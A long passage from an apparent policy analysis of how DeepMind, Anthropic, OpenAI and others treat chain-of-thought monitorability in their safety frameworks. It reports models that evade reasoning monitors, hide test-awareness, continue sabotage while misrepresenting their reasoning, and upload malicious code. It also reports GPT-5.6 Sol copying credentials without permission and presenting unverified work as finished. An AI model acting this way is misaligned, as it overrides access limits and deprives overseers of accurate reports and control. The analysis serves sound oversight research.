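DeepMind assessed the reasoning text itself using scores for legibility and coverage, which Emmons and colleagues proposed in 2025. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same final output. If a model's entire chain of thought for a long multiplication is "This comes to 7,006,652", the text is legible but its coverage is poor. A language model assigns both scores by following a standard prompt, so developers can apply the method to existing transcripts without knowing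 what the assessed model really did.

This makes the method much easier to use than OpenAI's suite, which needs specially designed tasks, but it detects less. A model might choose answer B because of a planted hint and then write a convincing derivation of B. A reader could follow every step to B, so the text could score well on both measures while omitting the real reason for the choice. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of how monitorable a model is by default, and recommend using them alongside tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor.

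DeepMind found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the output, with no drop from the previous generation.

DeepMind also disclosed that it fine-tuned Gemini 3 Pro on chains of thought that other models had generated, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for long ones. With "some minor exceptions", its other rewards did not depend on the chain of thought. DeepMind believed that this training created no significant pressure towards chains of thought that look safe or readable but misrepresent the model's reasoning. Since the chains of thought also appeared readable in practice, it concluded that they accurately reflect the model's reasoning on tasks where reasoning is necessary.

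That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The scores measure how the text reads, so the claim that it is accurate rests mainly on DeepMind's belief about what its training encouraged. A length penalty encourages omissions, and rewards for good answers can shape the reasoning indirectly, as Korbak and colleagues warned. The claim is more plausible when limited to tasks that require reasoning, but it then does not cover harmful actions simple enough for the model to carry out without writing anything down.

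### Gemini 4 Argon: a harder case

When Google reported on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it could no longer dismiss the risk of loss of control by pointing to weak capabilities. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on this risk, which assesses the model against the tracked level and separately assesses its alignment. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the summary, in which Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the stealth and situational awareness level, where "unmitigated" means without safeguards. "Approaching" is weaker than "reaching", but Gemini 3 Pro had been well short of the equivalent level eleven months earlier.

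Google responded with a platform for monitoring its agents. Its monitors read the agents' chain of thought and actions, and can alert a dedicated response team. Google counts chain-of-thought monitoring among its most effective techniques. To preserve it, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal.

Those monitors may be less reliable against a model that tries to evade them. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat CoT monitoring when motivated to do so, with some loss of performance on hard tasks. Thezvi also says that Argon is much more aware of being tested than before. In one quoted passage, Argon reasons that if it hijacked a compiler it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper, and that it must not do so. The passage is important to overseers because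 the reason Argon gives for behaving well is that people would hear about it.

Under the 2025 framework, these findings would have been direct evidence on whether the model had reached Level 2. The drop in performance on hard tasks would count against Level 2, since a complicated attack might fail if the model had to hide its planning. The successful evasions would count in favour of it, at least for harmful tasks that the model finds easy. Version 3.1 does not require Google to settle this question separately, and the monitor's weakness is instead one consideration in a general judgement about the remaining risk.

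Google concluded that its safeguards kept Argon safe to use, but it did not release it widely at once. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reports that a small group of testers got access first, while Google worked with the US government to offer it access. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's $200-a-month plan were to get access after testing ended.

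### Would a capability trigger catch an unreadable model?

Version 3.1 requires DeepMind to assess a new frontier model's capabilities before the model's first external release. DeepMind repeats the full assessment for a later version of the model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and only if DeepMind believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

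Suppose DeepMind updates a released model with training that penalises long reasoning more heavily. The new version gets the same benchmark scores but writes its reasoning in a shorthand that monitors cannot follow. The framework does not require a new assessment, because no capability has increased.

If the original model was below the tracked level, its misalignment risk is acceptable under the framework and no monitoring is required. DeepMind could reasonably argue that a model incapable of stealth does not become dangerous just because its reasoning is hard to read. But if the new version's reasoning is unreadable, equal benchmark scores are weaker evidence that the two models are equally capable, because nobody can check that reasoning for sandbagging.

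If the original model had already reached the tracked level, DeepMind would be making periodic risk assessments anyway. These "may take into account" its defences against misaligned models, and a careful assessor would notice that one of those defences had stopped working. The framework could lead DeepMind to catch the problem, but that would depend on the assessor's judgement and on the date of the next assessment, since DeepMind sets no interval.

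DeepMind fully assesses an entirely new model whatever its benchmark scores, but the stealth tests measure skill at deception. A model that reasons in its internal numbers could escape a CoT monitor without that skill, and it is unclear whether DeepMind would regard this as an "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". Under the February 2025 procedure, it would not have mattered why the monitor failed, but DeepMind would have assessed the monitor only for models it could not show to be below Level 1.

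This gap matters more because reasoning can become harder to monitor for reasons other than greater capability. Greater capability is one cause, since a model that can do more without writing leaves less for a monitor to read. Thezvi suggests indirect pressure from training as another, and that could occur without any jump in benchmark scores. The trend is not confined to Google's models. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. DeepMind could close much of the gap by also requiring a new assessment whenever its monitors catch substantially less in tests, whether or not the model's capabilities have changed.

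### xAI and Meta

xAI treats loss of control mainly as a matter of behaviour. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which it last updated on August 20, 2025, the company names malicious use and loss of control as the two main categories of risk under its Risk Management Framework. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, 2026, it measures the model's safety-relevant behaviour in the same two categories. It also assesses dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, but there the areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation.

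DeepMind's tracked level, by contrast, depends on what a model can do. A behavioural test can reveal bad tendencies in a model that is not yet capable of much harm. But the results would be less convincing if monitorability fell, because reviewers rely partly on the chain of thought to see whether a model recognised that it was being tested.

Meta's counterpart to these documents is the Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines it alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper proposes judging them all by whether an outside reader can trace how a company gets from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to its safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. For monitorability, this standard would require a company to publish how often its monitors catch misbehaviour, identify which safety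 claims depend on those monitors, and explain what protects people when they fail.

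## Anthropic: policy, risk reports and Claude releases

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has no provision on readable reasoning in its safety framework, whereas Google DeepMind names chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard it might apply. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets no threshold for monitorability or controllability and does not commit the company to keeping a model's reasoning readable. Anthropic instead commits to publishing an argument about how risky its models are. Under this policy, a fall in monitorability matters to a release only if it weakens that argument, and its effect depends on how much the argument relies on reading what Claude writes.

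### From required safeguards to required arguments

Anthropic moved to this approach in stages. The previous version of the policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that could automate entry-level AI research. The case had to identify the main misalignment risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it became increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company liked. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable.

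Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, extended the idea to all publicly released models. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

The policy distinguishes what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations alone, because it believes the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. One recommendation is that once companies rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

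Anthropic accepts that this argument may at first be simple and rely on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to combine several kinds of evidence and protection, such as restricting the models' access and reviewing their code, monitoring what the models do inside the company, or showing that the models cannot commit sabotage unnoticed or have no tendency to deceive. A readable chain of thought could help with most of these, but a developer could also make the argument without one.

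The closest the policy comes to a rule on reasoning is a general commitment about safeguards. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy deviations. For example, if it stated that its training rewards do not depend on Claude's reasoning, it would have to disclose a significant failure to keep them separate, but it would not have to retrain the model or delay its release.

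Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The goals summarised in the policy include keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour. Another is to assess Claude's alignment with the help of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside a model. None of these goals sets a target for readable reasoning.

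Such a target would be feasible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 1, 2027 deadline. A goal for monitorability could take the same form, such as a minimum recall that the company's monitors must achieve on every new model.

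### What the risk argument rests on

In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that it has overlooked severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, but claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it had. It is more confident that those safeguards would work against misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

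Claude's reasoning bears on several of the main claims, though none of them is that the reasoning is readable. A model is less able to act covertly if it has to write out its plans, so Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping" in its discussion of relevant capabilities. The chain of thought can also help reviewers interpret the alignment assessment, which Anthropic uses as evidence that it has not overlooked severe misalignment.

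Some of the safeguards would work without any written reasoning. Besides monitoring Claude's work after the fact, Anthropic reviews code changes and runs agents in sandboxes, which limit what the agents can reach. A sandbox blocks a forbidden connection whether or not the model has written down a reason for attempting it.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which reviews the training accidents described below, judges that Anthropic does not rely much on CoT monitorability for the claims in its risk report. The argument would therefore not fail if Claude's reasoning became unreadable, but the remaining evidence might become harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Reading the models'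 reasoning is one way to check for both.

### Reasoning exposed to the reward

Anthropic disclosed in the April update that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The reward function scores each attempt at a task. If its input includes the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

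The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It occurred in the parts of the training mix that covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, writes that the error went unnoticed for a long time.

A separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to grading, in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to grading, seemingly because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. Anthropic described the Opus 4 case in its pilot risk report on that model, and Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clearing it up.

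The reward function had access to the reasoning in 8% of episodes, but this figure does not show how much the access changed the model. In the experiments that OpenAI published in 2025, researchers deliberately penalised any sign of an intention to cheat. A reward function that grades a spreadsheet may give little weight to the accompanying reasoning, or it may favour reasoning that sounds careful and obedient. Because of this access, training may be part of the reason when Mythos Preview's chain of thought shows no sign of misbehaviour.

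Redwood Research mainly criticizes Anthropic's process. It suspects that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, though it calls this speculation. It estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a process for catching faulty tasks fairly reliably before training might have taken a couple of weeks.

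The arithmetic supports the first estimate. If the error affected 8% of episodes, an inspector who checked the reward function's input in 100 random episodes would expect to find the reasoning in about eight, and the chance of finding it in none would be about one in 4,000. But the inspector would need to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there, which Redwood Research considers a possible weak point.

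An error that affects 0.01% of samples is far harder to find, because a person would have to check about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one error. Redwood Research proposes an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and runs the reward function again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward function probably takes the reasoning as input. Redwood Research also suggests checking the end of training with particular care, because even a few faulty episodes there could plausibly affect the finished model.

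Redwood Research does not regard the accidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, since preserving monitorability was not among the company's top priorities. It thinks Anthropic takes more care over the central parts of its safety plan, and it praises the company for being open about the errors. It worries more that Anthropic will make similar mistakes when its models are more dangerous and AI systems do much of the development work. Later models could also inherit some of the problem if Anthropic began their training with reasoning from the affected models.

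Anthropic's August Risk Report again covered the exposure of reasoning to grading pressure, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* summarises as happening "quite a lot". The report also covers training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and agents that had access to sensitive resources but no monitoring. The missing monitoring matters to the wider argument because even safeguards that do not depend on readable reasoning have to be switched on.

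One commitment in the policy might eventually require Anthropic to protect its models' reasoning better. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could adopt it at no greater cost. Redwood Research praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, although OpenAI has had a similar accident. Even if Anthropic decided that this commitment applied, it would not have to delay a model while it caught up.

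### Whether Claude writes down less to begin with

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training but doubts that the accidents were the main cause. He thinks Claude does not distinguish sharply between its thinking space and its answer, and sometimes reasons in the answer. Developers grade answers, so habits that Claude learns in its answers may carry over to its chain of thought.

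For example, suppose Claude starts an answer with "I could just hard-code the expected result" and gets a low grade, so training discourages that sentence. If Claude treats its chain of thought much like its answers, it may stop writing such sentences there too, even though no grader has ever read the chain of thought. Greenblatt also thinks it plausible that Claude's early training examples showed models reaching conclusions without writing down their reasoning, and that Claude learned to do the same.

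He expects such pressure to affect mainly what Korbak and colleagues call propensity. Claude would stop writing down things it doesn't need to, but would not get better at solving hard problems without writing. A monitor could still catch a long, difficult plot but miss a simple shortcut that an OpenAI model might have mentioned.

This is an informed guess rather than a measurement, but it affects how to interpret Anthropic's results. If Claude's reasoning has always left out a lot, its monitorability could be low even if it stays the same from one release to the next. Anthropic could settle much of the question by running the same monitorability tests, with the same monitor, on its own models and another company's.

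Controllability results are compatible with Greenblatt's guess. Claude models had much more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models until GPT-6 Astra caught up. Anthropic's accidents could be one reason. Another could be the length of the reasoning, since a model that writes less has fewer chances to break an instruction about it. A reader of Redwood Research's article wondered whether controllability differs between software tasks and the three kinds of task where the exposure occurred. If the exposure gave Claude more control, the effect might be strongest in those three, although a habit learned in one kind of task can spread to others.

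More capable Claude models tend to have more control over their chain of thought. The increase is not dramatic, and it is clearer with a prompt from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) than with the default one. Models in the Mythos class usually have more control than those in the Opus class, but with the default prompt, Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1. A low score with one prompt therefore gives limited assurance about what a model could do with another.

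### When the reasoning and the behaviour disagree

Evaluators gave Mythos Preview a record of earlier work that already contained small actions compromising a research project, to test whether it would continue them. An early version of the model kept compromising the research in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did so, its output was much more likely than the other models' to misrepresent its reasoning.

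That mismatch suggests covert behaviour, and a monitor needs the chain of thought to detect it. Further training reduced the sabotage, but Mythos Preview was still about twice as likely as the older models to continue it.

Results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, also show the dependence on written reasoning. According to a summary of the card by the firm Digital Applied (2026), the model never completed sabotage undetected on the most realistic software benchmark when a monitor read its chain of thought. When evaluators added a line to the prompt that stopped the model from narrating its intentions, undetected sabotage rose to 9.2%.

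These two results should be considered together in a release decision, because the zero describes how well the monitor works only when Claude writes as it normally does. The 9.2% shows how easily that protection weakens, since a single added instruction was enough to change how Claude writes, without the model having to learn a new skill.

Even reasoning that looks candid can mislead. In one of several incidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Mythos 5 made elaborate efforts to publish malicious code on PyPI, the online library that supplies most Python software. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found that its models tended to disregard or misinterpret such evidence and acted recklessly in pursuit of their tasks. It considered this behaviour more serious than the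 forms it had described in earlier system cards.

A monitor could have learned from that text what Mythos 5 was doing, but not whether the model sincerely believed what it wrote. The model may have been honestly mistaken, or it may have settled on a belief that let it finish the task. A monitor that excused the upload because the reasoning mentioned a simulation would have been worse than one that looked only at the action.

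### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's strongest answer to these problems is to examine the model's internal activity for signs of what it is representing, including things it never writes down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, this analysis showed that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not say so in its chain of thought.

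Anthropic found something similar in Mythos 5's training. Digital Applied, citing the system card, reports that about 24% of episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded in coding tasks where cheating the grader was a high risk. It puts the cases in which the model actively exploited this at 6%. The awareness mostly affected how Mythos 5 presented its work, for instance by adding caveats and displays of openness, and did not affect the code. In real use the rate was about 3%.

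The 29% comes from behavioural tests of Mythos Preview and the 24% from training episodes of Mythos 5, so the two figures do not form a trend. Both support the objection that Claude leaves important thoughts unwritten, and both show that Anthropic can sometimes recover such thoughts by other means. A company that relied on the text alone could not have known how often Claude left them out.

With this method, however, researchers may detect that a model is representing the idea of a test but be unable to reconstruct a multi-step plan. Behavioural audits, another main part of Anthropic's evidence, are also weaker when a model suspects a test without writing this in its chain of thought.

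Anthropic's evidence therefore goes beyond the chain of thought, but its parts are not independent. The audits are most convincing when the model doesn't know it is being tested, and researchers check for this by examining its reasoning and its internals. If the reasoning becomes less informative, they have to rely more on interpretability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

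### How the findings entered release decisions

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate and on any release that depends on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already pose.

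Because there was no threshold for monitorability, no rule required these officials to hold back Mythos Preview over the training accident. Anthropic published the disclosure alongside its announcement of the model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic told customers that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in the two models, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. That comparison covers behaviour in tests and does not establish that monitors were as likely to catch misbehaviour by Mythos 5 or Fable 5 as by Opus 4.8.

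Anthropic's stated level of misalignment risk has risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave almost the same rating in its report on Opus 4.6. In the August 2026 Risk Report, it raised the rating to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

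These words are hard to compare because Anthropic doesn't define how much evidence each one requires. A reader can't tell how much Claude's monitorability would have to decline before Anthropic raised the rating from "low". Anthropic could make the rating more informative by stating which of its claims would fail if Claude stopped writing down its intentions, and what the rating would then be.

Outside review covers only part of the argument. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly already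 have crossed the threshold. METR did not review the section on misalignment, where the evidence about Claude's reasoning matters most.

Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company, in an amended share prospectus dated November 10, based this on the future models it expects and on its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The duty to seek external review applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether the announcement triggers that duty. Anthropic has separately pledged to admit embedded evaluators.

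The threshold also raises the standard of evidence that Anthropic recommends for the industry. Once AI systems can greatly accelerate research, they may produce much of the analysis used to judge their own safety. Anthropic advises developers who reach that point to examine carefully whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. For a chain of thought, that examination has to include the training record, because training may have shaped the text if the reward function took the reasoning as input.

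## OpenAI before GPT-6 Astra: the Preparedness Framework and GPT-5.4

Like Anthropic, OpenAI set no minimum for monitorability in the safety framework it followed before GPT-6 Astra. Outside the framework, it promised not to train its models' reasoning directly, but later found it had done so by accident. It also promised to publish a controllability score with each new frontier model, and by June 2026 those scores had begun to rise.

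### What the Preparedness Framework tracked

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In every frontier model it plans to release, OpenAI measures three Tracked Categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

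Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by automating cyberattacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and even while it is developing a Critical one. It committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

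Most of the required safeguards protect against people misusing or stealing a model. Among the High thresholds, only the one for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, and only for large-scale use inside OpenAI. The concern is that a model skilled at hacking could get around the sandboxes and monitors OpenAI uses to control it.

Monitorability is not a Tracked Category, which is understandable, since OpenAI reserves those for capabilities with an identifiable path to severe harm, and unreadable reasoning does no harm by itself. Monitorability is also missing from the framework's second list, the Research Categories. Controllability would have fitted well there, because OpenAI uses that list partly for capabilities that pose no direct risk but could undermine its safeguards.

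One Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, comes close to addressing monitorability. It covers models that deceive their overseers or collude with the models monitoring them, and would presumably include a model that deliberately hid its reasoning. OpenAI planned to require safeguards that still worked despite whatever ability or tendency it had discovered. But the category does not clearly cover a model that becomes harder to monitor without acting against its monitors, for instance because it no longer needs to write out as many steps.

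The Preparedness Framework mentions readable reasoning in an appendix of possible safeguards. The appendix lists five grounds for arguing that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm: the model cannot act autonomously, it has good values, it reliably follows instructions, people and other models oversee it effectively, or its environment gives it no means to do damage. Showing people the model's reasoning "faithfully and interpretably" is one way to support the claim about oversight. Others include AI monitors, human approval of actions, and logs that the model cannot edit.

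OpenAI suggested testing this oversight by having a red team train a hostile agent or act as one, and checking that the monitors had high recall, but it did not specify a threshold. It called the whole list illustrative, and a developer could rely on some of the five grounds without the others, so a model could lose its readable reasoning and still satisfy the framework.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

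OpenAI also promised to review its safeguards if it found reasonable evidence that they were not working as expected. A sharp fall in monitorability would be such evidence if the case for a release depended on monitors reading the chain of thought. But OpenAI expected to reuse most safeguards from one release to the next with little new stress-testing, so someone would have to notice that the new model no longer matched the assumptions behind the old safeguards.

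### The rule against training the reasoning

OpenAI has also committed, separately from the framework, not to put direct optimisation pressure on its frontier models' chains of thought. This means training should not reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* explains that this applies even when the aim is harmless, such as making the text shorter or more readable. The commitment follows from the 2025 experiments in which a penalised model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI concluded from them that natural monitorability is "very fragile".

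A similar idea had shaped OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. OpenAI wanted to keep the option of monitoring the model's thoughts, so it did not want to train them to comply with company policy or please users. This meant the raw thoughts could contain material that OpenAI did not want users to see, so it showed users a summary instead. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the raw thoughts.

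Hiding the raw text makes the rule easier to keep, because a company that published the text would have more reason to clean it up. But then outsiders cannot check for themselves whether the reasoning has changed. The rule also prohibits only direct pressure, not the indirect pressure from rewarding good-looking answers.

### GPT-5.4 Thinking and the first controllability score

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 5, 2026. Its system card was the first to include a controllability score, measured with CoT-Control, the test that gives models instructions about their own reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model followed the instructions in 0.3% of 10,000-character chains of thought, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

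OpenAI took this as a sign that the new model, though better at reasoning, was probably no better at disguising its reasoning. The Decoder describes one failed attempt, in which GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, remarked on the slip, and then used it four more times.

In a post accompanying the new test, OpenAI promised to report controllability alongside monitorability in the system cards of future frontier models. It said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

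GPT-5.4 Thinking had a lower average monitorability score than GPT-5 Thinking. The score fell most on a set of health questions, a test of whether stored memories influence answers, and the impossible coding tasks. But it improved substantially, to nearly 100%, on tests of misaligned behaviour by agents.

OpenAI's researchers read the runs behind the first two declines and concluded that the tests were flawed. In the health questions, the model had clearly discussed the extra evidence it received, and the monitor had correctly detected this. The scoring counted the detection as a false alarm because the evidence had not made the diagnosis more accurate. The memory test had a similar flaw. This explanation is convincing for those two tests but does not cover the coding tasks, where the monitor caught a smaller share of the cheating. OpenAI did not explain that decline, though the coding tasks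 are much closer to the misbehaviour that monitors need to catch. It said it would investigate the fall in the average further.

OpenAI did not say that these results affected the release. It treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity, so the framework required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. In discussing that risk, OpenAI relied mainly on the model's limits. It had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage research or escape, or that it could work independently for long enough to succeed. It based this partly on observing internal use of the similarly capable GPT-5.3-Codex. It did not use the monitorability scores to support the argument or explain whether their decline weakened it.

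### GPT-5.5: real declines and a changing test

In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported monitorability comparable to the rest of the GPT-5 series. By then it had dropped the memory test and a scheming test because of grading problems, and had adopted the corrected sampling method that Guan and colleagues published in April. Both changes were reasonable, but because of them the average in this card is not directly comparable with the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

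This time OpenAI found two declines it considered genuine, both on health questions. In one test, the monitor sometimes mistook a diagnosis the model had only considered for the one it had chosen. Clearer instructions to the monitor helped little. OpenAI noted that such cases were rare and that monitorability remained high, at 96%.

The other decline is more worrying. When a patient suggested a diagnosis, GPT-5.5 often described the suggestion in its reasoning as a possible trap and did not cite it as evidence. Yet across many runs, the suggestion made the model more likely to choose that diagnosis. A monitor reading any single run would reasonably conclude that the patient had not influenced the answer. OpenAI attributed the decline to the model's lower faithfulness, so a better monitor would not necessarily fix it.

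OpenAI also tested the monitor it uses on coding agents inside the company. The monitor rates the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. In ten runs on each of 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled severity 3, it gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On two sets of sabotage tasks, its recall was 99.1% and 100%. OpenAI had called for this kind of evidence in the Preparedness Framework's appendix, although 21 transcripts is a small sample.

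The monitor did worse when OpenAI removed a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate a problem that nobody had anticipated. It still rated 95% of severity 3 cases as at least severity 2, but it rated fewer than half of them as severity 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so most serious misbehaviour of a new kind might never have reached a person, even if the model had stated its intentions openly. OpenAI was developing further stages of monitoring to pass on unusual cases with lower ratings.

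### GPT-5.6 Sol: controllability rises

Controllability was low in GPT-5.5 but rose in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family OpenAI released in June 2026. OpenAI quoted its scores for a different length of reasoning in each card:

| Model | GPT-5.4 card: 10,000 characters | GPT-5.5 card: 50,000 characters | GPT-5.6 card: about 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 0.5% | not given |
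| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | not available | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not available | not available | 1.3% |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also excluded one type of instruction for technical reasons. The small differences between the earlier models probably mean little. GPT-5.2 Thinking even scored higher on the longer chains of thought, which are normally harder to control.

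Sol's increase is harder to dismiss because its score was about three times that of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found that it rose on all five benchmarks and for most types of instruction. Sol still failed almost 99 times in 100. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model in the same family, scored about as low as earlier models. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause of the increase.

thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that a model with a low score may be able to comply but not care what a user says about its chain of thought. GPT-5.2's failed attempts to avoid "XOR" suggest that inability is at least part of the explanation. But OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5 gives the objection some support. That model often discussed at length whether it should obey instructions about its reasoning, whereas Sol more often just followed them or failed without much comment. Some of Sol's higher score may therefore reflect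 greater willingness to comply. That is still bad for monitoring, because a model is easy to catch when it openly debates whether to hide something.

Sol's average monitorability was similar to GPT-5.5's, but it was higher in some situations and lower in others. Sol described planned deletions more explicitly, so a monitor could more easily spot destructive actions. Sol was harder to catch on impossible coding tasks and when its tools did not work. In the cases the monitor missed, Sol often recognised the problem in its reasoning and planned to disclose it, but then presented unverified work as finished. A CoT-only monitor saw the honest plan but not the misleading answer. A full-context monitor would have seen both, so this failure is a reason to combine the two kinds of evidence.

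The need for monitoring was also growing. OpenAI replayed parts of real coding sessions with Sol and GPT-5.5 and estimated that Sol took severity 3 actions more often, though still rarely. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, Sol searched hidden files for login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission, to keep a job running. OpenAI identifies such behaviour with a monitor that judges the chain of thought, so its estimate of how often Sol misbehaved also depended on Sol's reasoning being informative.

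### The accidental grading of reasoning

After the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI disclosed that some of its training had broken its rule against grading the chain of thought. OpenAI had built an automated system to detect such grading, and a scan of past training runs found that some graders, the language models that help decide how much reward each attempt earns, had been able to read the chain of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Press reports put the share of affected samples at under 3.8%. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives a figure of 1.5% of trajectories (recorded attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model with which OpenAI had reaffirmed its rule in March.

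OpenAI then looked for damage by comparing the scores of graders that could read the reasoning with those of graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also found that monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that model's monitorability, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

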